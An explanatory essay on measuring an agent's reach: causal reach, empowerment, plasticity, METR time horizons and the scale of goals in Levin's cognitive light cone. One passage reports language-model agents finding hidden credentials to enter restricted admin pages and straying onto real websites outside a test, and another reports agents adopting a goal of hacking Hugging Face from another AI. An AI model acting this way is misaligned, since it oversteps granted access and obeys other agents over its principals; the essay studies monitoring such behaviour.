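# Capacity for influence and the scale of goals in measures of agent reach

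## What it means to ask how far an agent reaches

An agent's reach is the extent of the world, in space and time, that falls within its influence or its aims. Biologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed several measures of it. An agent's influence and aims can differ greatly in scale. For example, a chemist looks for a refrigerant that won't poison or burn the family that owns the refrigerator, and finds one. Manufacturers fill millions of machines with it, and the compound drifts upward and damages the ozone layer. A prisoner writes letters and essays to promote world peace, but few of them leave the building and they change almost nothing. The chemist affects far more of the world than the prisoner, despite having a much narrower aim.

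Asking how far an agent reaches combines at least four questions. One is how far a system's effects extend, whether or not it aims at anything. This is its *causal reach*, and the chemist's covers the planet. Another is how many distinguishable outcomes the system could bring about through the actions open to it, whatever it actually does. This is its *capacity for influence*. If the chemist had three compounds on the bench and industry would have adopted any of them, the chemist could have produced three different atmospheres, even if a coin toss settled the choice.

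Reach can also mean the extent of what the system knows about. The prisoner may follow wars on the far side of the world in the newspapers, while the chemist did not know that the compound would reach the ozone layer. Finally, a system's *pursued reach* is the extent of the outcomes it acts to bring about, either for their own sake or as means to something else. The damage to the ozone layer lies outside the chemist's pursued reach because it was a *side effect*, an effect that was no part of the reason for the action. World peace lies inside the prisoner's pursued reach only because he works for it rather than merely wishing for it.

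### Why anyone measures reach

One reason to ask how far an agent reaches is to compare different kinds of agents. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue that no unified framework exists for comparing forms of cognition, and they want one that covers cells, brains, artificial agents and groups of humans and AIs working together. Reach is an attractive measure for this because it doesn't require the systems to share an anatomy. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), for example, contrasts a bacterium that tracks the sugar around it with a person who can work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. That comparison uses the *cognitive light cone*, Michael Levin's term for the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) states that distances in a light cone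 diagram represent the size of a system's goals, not how far away it can sense, so an astronomer who observes distant galaxies doesn't necessarily have goals on that scale.

The other motive is to judge AI systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal impact on it. They score it from 0, for a system that can only observe, to 5, for one with comprehensive control over a physical environment. An AI financial adviser that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Because efficacy depends on the environment and the available tools, the same model can score low in one deployment and high in another, even if its goals are the same in both.

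Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score goals separately from impact, by how many subgoals an agent can sequence and balance. They suggest *empowerment* (the most information an agent's actions could carry to its own later sensor readings) as a possible metric for impact alone. They are right to keep influence and goals apart, but goal complexity is different from pursued reach. Winning at Go, for example, takes a long and intricate plan, but the goal concerns only one board.

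A drone shows why an agent's goal matters as well as its impact. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, and that even the pizza drone is dangerous if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone's capacity for influence is the same in all these cases, but its goals or beliefs differ. Asking what the operator wanted does not always reveal an agent's goal. Levine notes that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that they got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human.

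### Causal models, policies and units of information

One small example can illustrate all the tools needed to state this precisely. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse at the centre of a short track. Cheese lies to the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse observes which before running one way or the other.

A *causal model* lists the variables in a situation, uses arrows to show which variables directly affect which others, and gives the probabilities of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. The model of the mouse's situation has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse runs, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The cheese's position affects which way the mouse runs, and both affect whether it gets the cheese.

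A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that determines a system's action from its situation. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' examples, a mouse's policy is to run towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2.

An *intervention* sets one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms alone. In Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but switching on a smoke machine does not. Similarly, seeing the mouse run left should raise the probability that the cheese is on the left from 0.5 to 0.8, but picking the mouse up and sending it left should leave the probability at 0.5, since moving a mouse does not move the cheese. A system's capacity for influence depends on what interventions on its actions would change downstream. Answering questions about its goals often requires intervening on its circumstances instead, to see whether its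 behaviour adjusts.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. A mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time then has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0 for a mouse that runs at random and 1 for a mouse that never errs. Levine explains, in presenting the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, that multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the agent's preferences. The size of a utility therefore doesn't indicate the scale of a goal. A crumb of cheese and world peace can both be worth +1, but the goals differ in scale because the utility function for the cheese depends on a track a few steps long, while the one for world peace depends on relations among all states.

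The *bit* and the *nat* are units of information. A person gains one bit by learning the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, such as which side the cheese is on. Four equally likely answers give two bits, eight give three, and *n* give log₂ *n*. Nats use the natural logarithm instead, so one bit is about 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so a value of 0.69 in their results is one bit.

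An observer who cannot see the cheese but watches the 80-per-cent mouse run gets partial information about where the cheese is, about 0.28 bits (0.19 nats). Bits measure how many alternatives can be distinguished, not how big they are, so a switch for a desk lamp and a switch for a city's power supply each offer one bit.

### Two accounts of having a goal

None of these tools determines when a system has a goal, and the two main answers to that question differ even for something as simple as a thermostat.

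*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what an object will do. The first uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The second assumes that the object will behave as designed, which is how anyone knows when an alarm clock will ring. The third, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, treats the object as a rational agent: one works out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this third way really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to look for.

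An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. We could say that a lectern wants above all to stay where it is, but Dennett points out that this gives us no new predictive power, since we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the desire to fit. He credits Robert Nozick with a harder objection, that we might have no goals from the point of view of Martians so good at physics that they could predict our every movement without mentioning beliefs. Dennett thinks the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless different finger movements and vocal vibrations would have had the same effect on the market, and only a description of what the broker wants picks out what they have in common.

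The thermostat barely qualifies by this standard. Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case as could still be of interest. We may grant it a handful of beliefs (the room is too cold, the boiler is off) and fewer desires, but the same mechanism attached to other equipment could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its "desire" is about this room's temperature only because somebody connected it to this room. If the device were also given a way to see occupants shivering, some information about geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other settings, until it became natural to credit it with a goal about heat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contains a stricter test. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single physiological explanation covers all and only those cases, so saying "it wants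 food" unifies them. A simple thermostat seems to fail this test, because one mechanism explains every closing of its switch and talk of wanting unifies nothing further.

The feedback account is older and more willing to credit a thermostat with purpose. It comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful when it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, and they hold that all such behaviour requires *negative feedback*, meaning signals from the goal that correct the system when it strays. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, because its movement, however orderly, is not directed to a final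 condition. A gun has no purpose of its own either, because its user supplies the aim.

The essay's examples do not include a thermostat, but its definition fits one well. A thermostat compares the temperature with a set point and switches on the boiler when the room is too cold, and the heat removes the difference. But the essay attributes purpose only to objects that supply the energy for their own output, so the goal belongs to the thermostat and boiler together. This is a small example of the claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. Levine offers another reason to look at the whole arrangement. A thermostat with its output wired to an air conditioner will keep chilling a room that is already too cold.

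The feedback account also counts too many things as goal-directed. A ball nudged up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, but nobody wants to say that reaching the bottom was its goal. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses a similar proposal by Francis Heylighen, that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to its usual state after disturbances. Heylighen excludes the ball by restricting goals to systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium, roughly those that need a steady supply of energy to keep going. The 1943 requirement that a system power its own behaviour would also exclude it. Both restrictions look reasonable, but they are additions to the basic idea of correcting deviations.

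The accounts can also disagree about the prisoner. If he gets no news, he can't learn whether peace is nearer, so on a strict reading of the feedback account he is not pursuing it. On Dennett's account he can still be pursuing peace, because the hypothesis that he wants it still predicts what he writes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) takes a third approach, treating goals as representations, cognitive states that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world to organise behaviour. A set point that can only trip one switch hardly meets this standard.

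### Five examples

Two further cases help distinguish the questions because neither involves a mind. A large volcanic eruption can cool the whole planet for a year or more. A broadcast tower can send any of an enormous number of messages to everyone in range.

| | How far its effects extend | What it could influence | What it knows about | What it acts to bring about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volcano** | The global climate, for a year or more | Nothing, unless eruptions count as actions open to it | Nothing | Nothing |
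| **Broadcast tower** | Every receiver in range, and whatever listeners then do | A great deal: each message is a different outcome | Nothing | Nothing; its operators have the goals |
| **Thermostat** | One room, and the fumes from the boiler | Very little: boiler on or boiler off | At most, the temperature at its sensor | One room at the set temperature, if it has a goal at all |
| **Chemist** | The ozone layer, for decades | A great deal, through the choice of compound | Refrigerants, but not their effect on ozone | A refrigerator that is safe to own |
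| **Prisoner** | A cell and a few correspondents | Very little | World affairs, if newspapers reach him | Peace among all nations |

Some of these entries are debatable, especially the volcano's second one. It is a mistake to infer the fourth column from the second by assuming that a system able to influence a great deal must be pursuing outcomes on the same scale.

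## Large influence without goals in volcanoes and broadcast towers

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines and cooled the planet. The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates that the volcano's cloud held about 22 million tons of sulphur dioxide. The gas combined with water to form droplets of sulphuric acid, which blocked some sunlight. NASA reports that particles in the stratosphere blocked 10 to 100 times as much light as before the eruption, and that the Earth's surface was measurably cooler for almost two years. The American Geosciences Institute says global temperatures fell by half a degree Celsius, while the USGS says only that some regions cooled by up to half a degree.

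A volcanic eruption has an enormous causal reach. To compare it with a capacity for influence, we have to treat it as a variable with two values, one for a year with an eruption and one for a year without. Such a variable gives at most one bit, and only if both values are equally likely. If the chance of an eruption were 1 in 500, learning whether it had happened would give about 0.02 bits on average. A thermostat has effects that nobody outside the room will notice, but if its dial has 16 settings that each hold the room at a noticeably different temperature, whoever turns it can choose among 16 outcomes, which is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

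Making an eruption bigger doesn't add bits. According to the USGS, Tambora's 1815 eruption lowered global temperatures by as much as 3 °C, and people in parts of Europe and North America remembered 1816 as the year without a summer. Whether Tambora erupts is still one bit. If eruptions came in 16 distinguishable sizes, the size could carry 4 bits, like the dial. But 16 distinguishable puffs from a kettle would carry 4 bits too, because the number of bits depends on how many alternatives there are, not on how large they are.

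Even one bit overstates a volcano's influence, because nothing in it selects between erupting and not erupting. Magma pressure and the strength of the rock determine when it erupts, but this isn't a policy, a rule leading from a situation to an action, because no separate part of the volcano contains the rule. A thermostat does have such a part. We can reverse its switch, or replace the switch with a coin toss, without changing the boiler, the room or the thermometer. In a volcano, the pressure that would have to serve as the observation is also the force that breaks the rock, so we couldn't change how the volcano responds to pressure without changing the mountain. If an engineer could trigger or prevent the eruption, there would be a policy and a bit of influence over the climate, but both would belong to the engineer.

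### Empowerment and the two walkers

Empowerment puts a number on what an agent could bring about. As Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in *Empowerment* (2005), it is a *channel capacity*, a quantity from communication engineering. A sender transmits a signal, noise may corrupt it on the way, and the capacity of the channel is the most information that the received signal can carry about the sent one when the sender uses the channel as well as possible. Klyubin and colleagues put the agent at both ends of the channel. It sends by acting, the world carries the signal, and it receives through its own sensors:

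$$E = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,\,s} p(a)\, p(s \mid a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$$

Here *a* is a sequence of *n* actions and *s* is the agent's sensor reading *n* steps after it began. The probability of that reading after that sequence is *p*(*s* | *a*), which depends on the agent's body and surroundings. The probability that the agent uses the sequence is *p*(*a*), and *p*(*s*) is the probability of the reading averaged over all sequences, weighted by *p*(*a*). The logarithm compares how likely a reading is after one sequence with how likely it is in general, so it is zero if the sequence makes no difference. The sum is the *mutual information* between actions and readings, which is the average number of bits that can be learned from a reading about what the agent did. The "max" is the highest value of this sum over every possible *p*(*a*).

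Suppose a lever sets a lamp as intended 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. An agent that can see the lamp then has an empowerment of 0.28 bits, the same figure as for the observer who watched the 80-per-cent mouse. If the lever worked only half the time, the lamp's state would not depend on how the agent set the lever, and the agent's empowerment would be zero.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, the same three researchers place an agent on an endless square grid. At each step it can move one cell left, right, forward or back, or stay put, and it senses exactly where it is. Each action sequence leads with certainty to a single cell, so the agent sends the most information by making all the reachable cells equally likely, and its empowerment is log₂ of their number. In one step it can reach 5 cells, which gives 2.32 bits. In two steps it has 25 possible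 sequences but can reach only 13 cells, because some sequences end in the same place, such as left-then-forward and forward-then-left. Its empowerment is therefore 3.70 bits rather than 4.64.

The agent can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells in *n* steps, which is 61 cells (5.93 bits) in five steps and 20,201 cells (14.3 bits) in a hundred. An agent that can go twenty times as far has less than two and a half times as many bits, so bits are a poor guide to distance even on a bare grid, where more bits do mean more territory.

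Two walkers start in the same cell and take two steps each. One chooses every move at random, with equal chances for all five actions. The other is on her way to see a friend and always goes two cells north. The random walker's final position carries 3.54 bits of information about the moves that led to it, slightly less than the maximum because random moves often cancel out. The purposeful walker's final position carries none, since it is the same every time. Both walkers have an empowerment of 3.70 bits, because empowerment is the maximum over every possible *p*(*a*) and doesn't depend on the policy a walker actually follows.

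Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) accept this in *Keep Your Options Open*. They explain that to measure an agent's potential influence, we can imagine removing its controller and studying the body that remains. Whatever makes one walker purposeful and the other not is in the controller.

An agent's empowerment depends as much on its sensors as on its actions. Klyubin and colleagues add a box to the grid. If the agent can both push and see the box, its five-step empowerment close to the box rises as high as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions. If it can push the box but not see it, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, even though it pushes the box around just as much. In another of their examples, a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but that control adds nothing to your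 empowerment if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly.

By the same reasoning, the chemist had no empowerment over the ozone layer, since the chemist had no instrument readings or reports of what was happening to it. Yet each of the three compounds the chemist could choose would have led to a different atmosphere. Empowerment can therefore be much smaller than a system's capacity for influence, which includes outcomes the system never perceives. This matters most for long-delayed or distant effects, which an agent is least likely to sense.

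Empowerment is sometimes higher near places that look like goals. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, computed it for a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with four stops, where a passenger waits at one stop and wants to go to another. Over three actions, the values they plot range from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to about 5 to 16 equally available outcomes. The values rise near the waiting passenger and, once the passenger is in the car, near the destination, which are the places a taxi driver would try to reach.

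But nobody had given this taxi a goal. The values rise there because picking someone up or dropping them off is one more thing that a taxi could do in those places, and they would be the same for a driver who hates passengers. A designer can build an agent that heads for states of high empowerment, and Jung and colleagues describe how this rule leads a simulated agent to keep a pole balanced. It then behaves as if it had a goal because it follows the rule, not because it has empowerment. (Whether agents with quite different goals tend to seek influence as a means is another matter.)

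### One receiver or a million

With a broadcast tower, we can hold the capacity fixed and vary the causal reach. Suppose a tower can send any one of 2ᵏ messages, so that each transmission carries up to *k* bits, and every receiver in range picks up the message perfectly. If a million households tune in instead of one, each gets the same message, and someone who collected all million recordings would learn no more about it than someone who had just one. The tower's capacity is still *k* bits, but its causal reach has grown from one household to a million.

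The listeners' later actions can't raise the figure. If the message is a flood warning and a million people leave the coast, their movements can reveal at most the *k* bits that were broadcast. If poor reception makes each listener miss part of the message, they can piece together more of it by pooling what they heard, but they can never recover more than *k* bits.

A telephone exchange connected to the same million households, by contrast, could send each household its own *k*-bit message, so its capacity is a million times *k* bits. Its causal reach is about the same as the tower's. Either quantity can therefore change by a factor of a million while the other stays the same.

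A bare tower has zero *empowerment* because it has no sensors. If engineers attach a monitoring receiver to the mast and count it as part of the tower, the tower's empowerment rises to *k* bits, but its effect on listeners stays the same.

None of these changes gives the tower a goal. If people ignore the flood warning, the tower does nothing to correct this. We can predict tomorrow's programmes fairly well by asking what the station's editors want, but asking what the tower would want doesn't help. A soap company could take over the tower from a weather service overnight, and the tower's capacity and causal reach would stay the same.

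### Influence in both directions

A natural reply is that the tower affects the world but doesn't respond to it. Perhaps a system has a goal once it does both.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, provide a way to measure the other direction. An agent's *plasticity* is the amount of influence that its observations have on its actions. At each step, they ask how many bits the observations so far give about the agent's next action, beyond what its earlier actions already gave, and they add up the answers over whatever stretch of time is of interest. This sum is the *directed information* from observations to actions. If we want to know how plastic the agent could be across a range of environments, we take the highest total that any of them produces:

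$$\text{plasticity} = \max_{e} \; I(O \rightarrow A)$$

where *O* stands for the observations, *A* for the actions and *e* for an environment in the range. A tower that plays a fixed tape has zero plasticity in every environment.

The "mirror" in the title refers to a theorem that an agent's plasticity is its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. Abel and colleagues define an agent as a rule, possibly random, that takes the history of an exchange and produces the next action. They define an environment as a rule that takes the history and produces the next observation. Because these are the same kind of object, swapping their labels also swaps plasticity and empowerment. The paper illustrates this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, who are each other's environment. The extent to which Bob's play sways Alice's is both Alice's plasticity and Bob's empowerment. A player with more chips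 has more possible bets, so as Alice wins chips she becomes more empowered and Bob has more to respond to.

They also prove that there is a tradeoff between plasticity and empowerment. For an agent in a given environment over a given stretch of time, the two together cannot exceed a limit that depends on the length of the stretch and the number of possible actions and observations. They describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss controls the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but not affect it. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse has full control but learns nothing about the coin. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control and can learn something. It can alternate between learning and control by walking up and down the corridor, but it can't have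 the maximum of both at once.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This would be a bad test for having a goal, and they don't offer it as one. For example, a worn telegraph relay might sit on a loop of line. At each step, the relay sends either a pulse or no pulse. The line carries the signal back to the relay but reverses it one time in five. The relay then repeats what it received, except that one time in ten it sends the opposite.

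Influence runs both ways here. After the loop has run for a step or two, the relay's plasticity is about 0.36 bits per step and its empowerment, under its actual policy, is about 0.10 bits per step. This makes it an agent under the proposed criterion, but it is hard to identify a goal for it. It can't prefer pulses to silence, because exchanging the two throughout would leave its behaviour unchanged. On the feedback account it has no goal, not even passing signals on faithfully, because when the line reverses a signal, the relay passes on the mistake without correcting it. On Dennett's account, attributing to it a wish to repeat signals would be as empty as attributing to the lectern a wish to stay where it is.

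The thermostat that Levine rewires to an air conditioner shows a related problem. The room and the switch still influence each other, but this influence now drives the temperature away from the set point. To identify a system's goal, we need to know which way its influence pushes things, and neither plasticity nor empowerment measures this.

Two-way influence, measured in this way, isn't necessary for a goal either. Suppose the prisoner gets no news and sends out the same plea for peace on the first of every month, whatever happens in his cell. His plasticity over those months is zero, but he may still be writing for the sake of peace. One could reply that his observations shaped his actions when he decided on the plan, and that we should measure from then. That is reasonable, but the answer then depends on when we start measuring.

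Abel and colleagues note that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, one where the agent's actions determine all its observations. A thermostat in a perfectly predictable room would have none, but opening a window to random gusts of cold air would make its plasticity positive. If the thermostat has a goal, it surely had that goal before the window was opened. Abel and colleagues say that a variant based on an agent's beliefs or memories would avoid this result, since a predictable world can still surprise an agent that remembers only a little of it. That variant may well be a better measure of how the world shapes an agent, but it still wouldn't identify what the agent is trying to do.

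### Empowerment scores for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply measures of this kind to AI systems. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) wanted to evaluate language model agents without having to write a goal and a scoring rule for every test. The original definition of empowerment takes the maximum over everything an agent could do, but their *effective empowerment* uses the agent's actual policy. They also define it in terms of the state of the environment instead of the agent's sensor readings. Effective empowerment is the amount of information, in bits and averaged over a run, that the agent's current action gives about the state of the environment a random number of steps later, beyond what the current state already gives.

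Under effective empowerment, the two walkers no longer score the same. The walker who always goes north scores zero, because an action that was certain in advance carries no information. A capable agent that pursues only one goal could therefore score very low. This doesn't happen in the experiments because the agents receive many goals, so they act differently in the same situation from one run to the next. An agent scores well if its actions reliably lead to different places depending on the goal it was given. The score therefore depends on the variety of goals in the runs, which the experimenters supplied.

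The calculation is difficult with text because the same state can be described in different words. A method that counts how often one state follows another would treat "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. Song and colleagues trained a neural network to convert descriptions into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The network also learns to score how well a present situation predicts a later one, both with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The estimate of effective empowerment is the average gain in this score from knowing the action.

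They first tried the method on text versions of a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also compute the true values. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. In these games, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn higher rewards. When the agents were prevented from reasoning in writing before they acted, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

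The results in more realistic settings are mixed. Song and colleagues compared four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a collection of mock websites for testing agents that browse the web. In three of the four domains, effective empowerment and reward had a rank correlation between 0.83 and 0.94, though four models are not many to rank. In the fourth, online shopping, the two were unrelated. They suggest that agents could navigate the shopping site well enough but failed at reasoning about prices. When they pooled all the domains, the correlation was 0.39, still higher than for simpler measures such as the number of different states an agent visited.

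The cases where empowerment didn't match performance are more revealing than the averages. One of the four, a Qwen model, did badly on the mock version of Reddit but scored about as high on empowerment as two better models. In 40 per cent of its runs it had visited external websites, including the real Reddit, and the variety of pages it reached inflated its score. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, three sizes of Qwen model ranked as expected on airline tasks, with scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 from smallest to largest. On retail tasks, where they solved only 3 to 7 per cent of the problems, the order was reversed. The smaller models issued many different invalid commands and got many different error messages. Their actions affected what happened next, so they scored well, much as our relay would.

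Song and colleagues also tested access to restricted systems by removing the automatic login from a mock shop's administration pages, so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can.) They infer that effective empowerment could help to detect when an agent is gaining control of a system, without anyone listing the dangerous moments beforehand. This would be useful for monitoring AI agents, since it is often worth knowing that an agent has gained control, whatever its purpose. But the score would rise by the same amount whether or not the agent was authorised to use the password.

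Song and colleagues mainly conclude that effective empowerment is a proxy for general capability that doesn't depend on any particular goal. They base this partly on an earlier theoretical result that, if rewards are spread uniformly over the possible states, an agent's empowerment sets a lower bound on its average reward. The experiments give the conclusion some support, at least where agents differ in skill and getting around the environment is the main difficulty. But a measure that averages over goals can't be used to identify which goal an agent has, or how large that goal is. Song and colleagues accept a version of this when they write that empowerment measures what an agent does to its environment and not whether its actions advance the task. They also point out that it misses an agent's indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it is an incomplete measure of influence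 too.

### Task length in hours

A better-known measure of AI capability is expressed in hours, which makes it even easier to confuse with the scale of a goal. METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the *50% time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time human experts take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The 2025 estimate for OpenAI's o3 was around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

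METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current results. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon summarizes uneven performance. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and gives varying results on the rest.

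METR last updated its chart on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Levine puts the leading horizon that month at about sixteen hours. But METR warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is therefore best read as the limit of what the test can reliably measure, and the real figure could be a good deal higher.

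METR says that a model's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it, so a sixteen-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work on its own for sixteen hours. METR adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task also has to be a single piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a model can't build up a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

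The hours also don't measure how far into the future a model cares about. A hobbyist might spend sixteen hours building a ship in a bottle that will sit on a shelf, while a landowner can take under a minute to sign a deed that protects a forest for the next century. METR's own tasks are closer to building the ship. They are self-contained, and a program can check whether the model has succeeded, so a model could pass every one of them without caring what happened after the check.

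## What the scale of a goal is

Levine points out that METR can measure a model's time horizon without defining what a goal is. To compare goals by size, however, we have to decide which property of a goal to measure. The best-known answer is the cognitive light cone, which the biologist Michael Levin introduced in 2019 and has since described in several ways that don't quite agree.

### From what an agent can affect to what it can aim at

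To compare any two agents, whatever they are made of, Levin (2019) proposed in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* that each has a boundary in space and time around the events it can "measure, model, and try to affect". His diagram puts time on the vertical axis, collapses space onto the horizontal one and places the agent at the centre. The boundary extends down into the past as far as the agent remembers, and up into the future as far as it can anticipate. A tick has a tiny boundary because it senses and acts only on what is right next to it. A dog remembers a good deal, but nobody can get it to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans can anticipate decades ahead and sometimes try to change things on a planetary scale.

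This wording mixes abilities with goals, since measuring and affecting are abilities and only "try" refers to a goal. Levin's summary of the paper omits trying and describes an agent's area of concern as the volume of space and time over which it can take measurements, exert influence and link separate events. By that description, an engineer who could set off a volcano and read the world's thermometers would have a planet-sized area of concern, even if her only goal was to get home for dinner.

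Levin's later descriptions concentrate on goals. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, says that the cone marks the scale of an agent's possible goals, not what it can sense and affect, though the paper's next section returns to the 2019 wording. The paper also draws two separate cones, one for the states an agent could physically reach and one for the states it cares about. Neither has to contain the other, because an agent can care about something too far away to interact with and can reach states it doesn't care about.

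Levin's theory of cancer shows why the later wording is better. He holds that electrical connections between healthy cells let them work together to maintain whole organs, and that a cell which loses these connections goes back to looking after itself. Its goals shrink to the size of one cell. But the cell may then spread through the body and kill the organism, so its effects grow as its goals shrink. Levin says the cell's boundary moves inwards, whereas a boundary around its effects would move outwards.

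He cites experiments in which researchers changed the voltage of certain cells in genetically normal tadpoles and made pigment cells spread like a cancer. In other experiments, the opposite change in voltage prevented tumours that human cancer genes would normally have caused. These results are good evidence that electrical signals matter in cancer, but they don't directly measure the size of a cell's goals.

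### A caption that brings influence back in

Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) also use both ideas in *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, a preprint posted in April that uses cognitive light cones to define what economists call externalities. They want to limit what counts as a person's choice. They argue that in standard economics, a man who puts up with his neighbour's noisy parties has chosen the noise, and by the same reasoning he has chosen the orbit of Mars. The only limit is his physical light cone, which contains everything his actions could influence, so they propose the cognitive light cone as a narrower limit.

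In their text, the cone has its usual meaning, the largest goal an agent can pursue. It represents the scale of the agent's set points, not the reach of its sensors or effectors (the parts it acts with). In the caption to their Figure 2, however, the cone represents both the size of an agent's possible goals and how far its influence and access to information extend.

The caption is at least careless, because it describes influence and information as extending "into past and future", and nothing can influence the past. It must mean that information extends into the past and influence into the future. The figure shows a tick, a dog and a human, like the 2019 diagram, so the caption may also reuse the old wording.

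More charitably, the caption could be describing an upper limit on the goals a system can successfully regulate, while the text describes the goals within that limit. Lyons and colleagues think of goals as a control engineer would. To hold something at a set point, a system has to detect deviations and correct them, so its information and influence limit the goals it can regulate.

Other passages support this reading. Lyons and colleagues say that what lies outside the cone depends on what a system can effectively regulate, and point out that seeing and feeling a tumour doesn't enable anyone to cure it. They also say that a person who can't make decisions about carbon monoxide has a gap in their cone, which a detector can fill. The detector changes what the person can do about one threat to their life without changing what they want, which is presumably to stay alive.

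So the link is defensible, but we can't infer the size of an agent's goals from its influence. Influence sets only an upper limit, and an agent's goals can fall below it, as the engineer with the volcano shows. The limit also applies only to what an agent can *regulate*. The prisoner can't regulate relations between states, but he acts to bring about peace, so his pursued reach extends well beyond his influence.

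Lyons and colleagues also apply the cone to chess, and say that the best engines pursue their goals further into the tree of possible moves than people can. But engines and people have the same goal, checkmate on one board, so the engines' ability to plan further ahead is a difference in skill rather than in the scale of the goal.

In *A discussion between John Vervaeke, Gregg Henriques, Justin McSweeny, and Mike Levin*, Levin called the published version of the concept "very much a 1.0 vision" and said he was working on a better one.

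### A definition

We can define the scale of a goal without mentioning influence at all. Describe the world by a list of variables, each of which has a place and a time, such as the temperature of this room at noon tomorrow. A goal assigns a utility to every combination of their values. It *depends on* a variable if changing that variable alone can change the utility:

$$D(u) = \{\, i : u(v) \neq u(v') \text{ for some } v, v' \text{ that differ only in variable } i \,\}$$

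Here *u* is the utility function, *v* and *v*′ are two settings of all the variables, and *D*(*u*) is the set of variables the goal depends on. The scale of the goal is the extent of space and time these variables cover.

The settings have to include combinations that rarely or never occur. A room's temperature and its thermometer's reading usually match, so someone who considered only normal cases couldn't tell which one the goal was about. Interventions are useful for the same reason.

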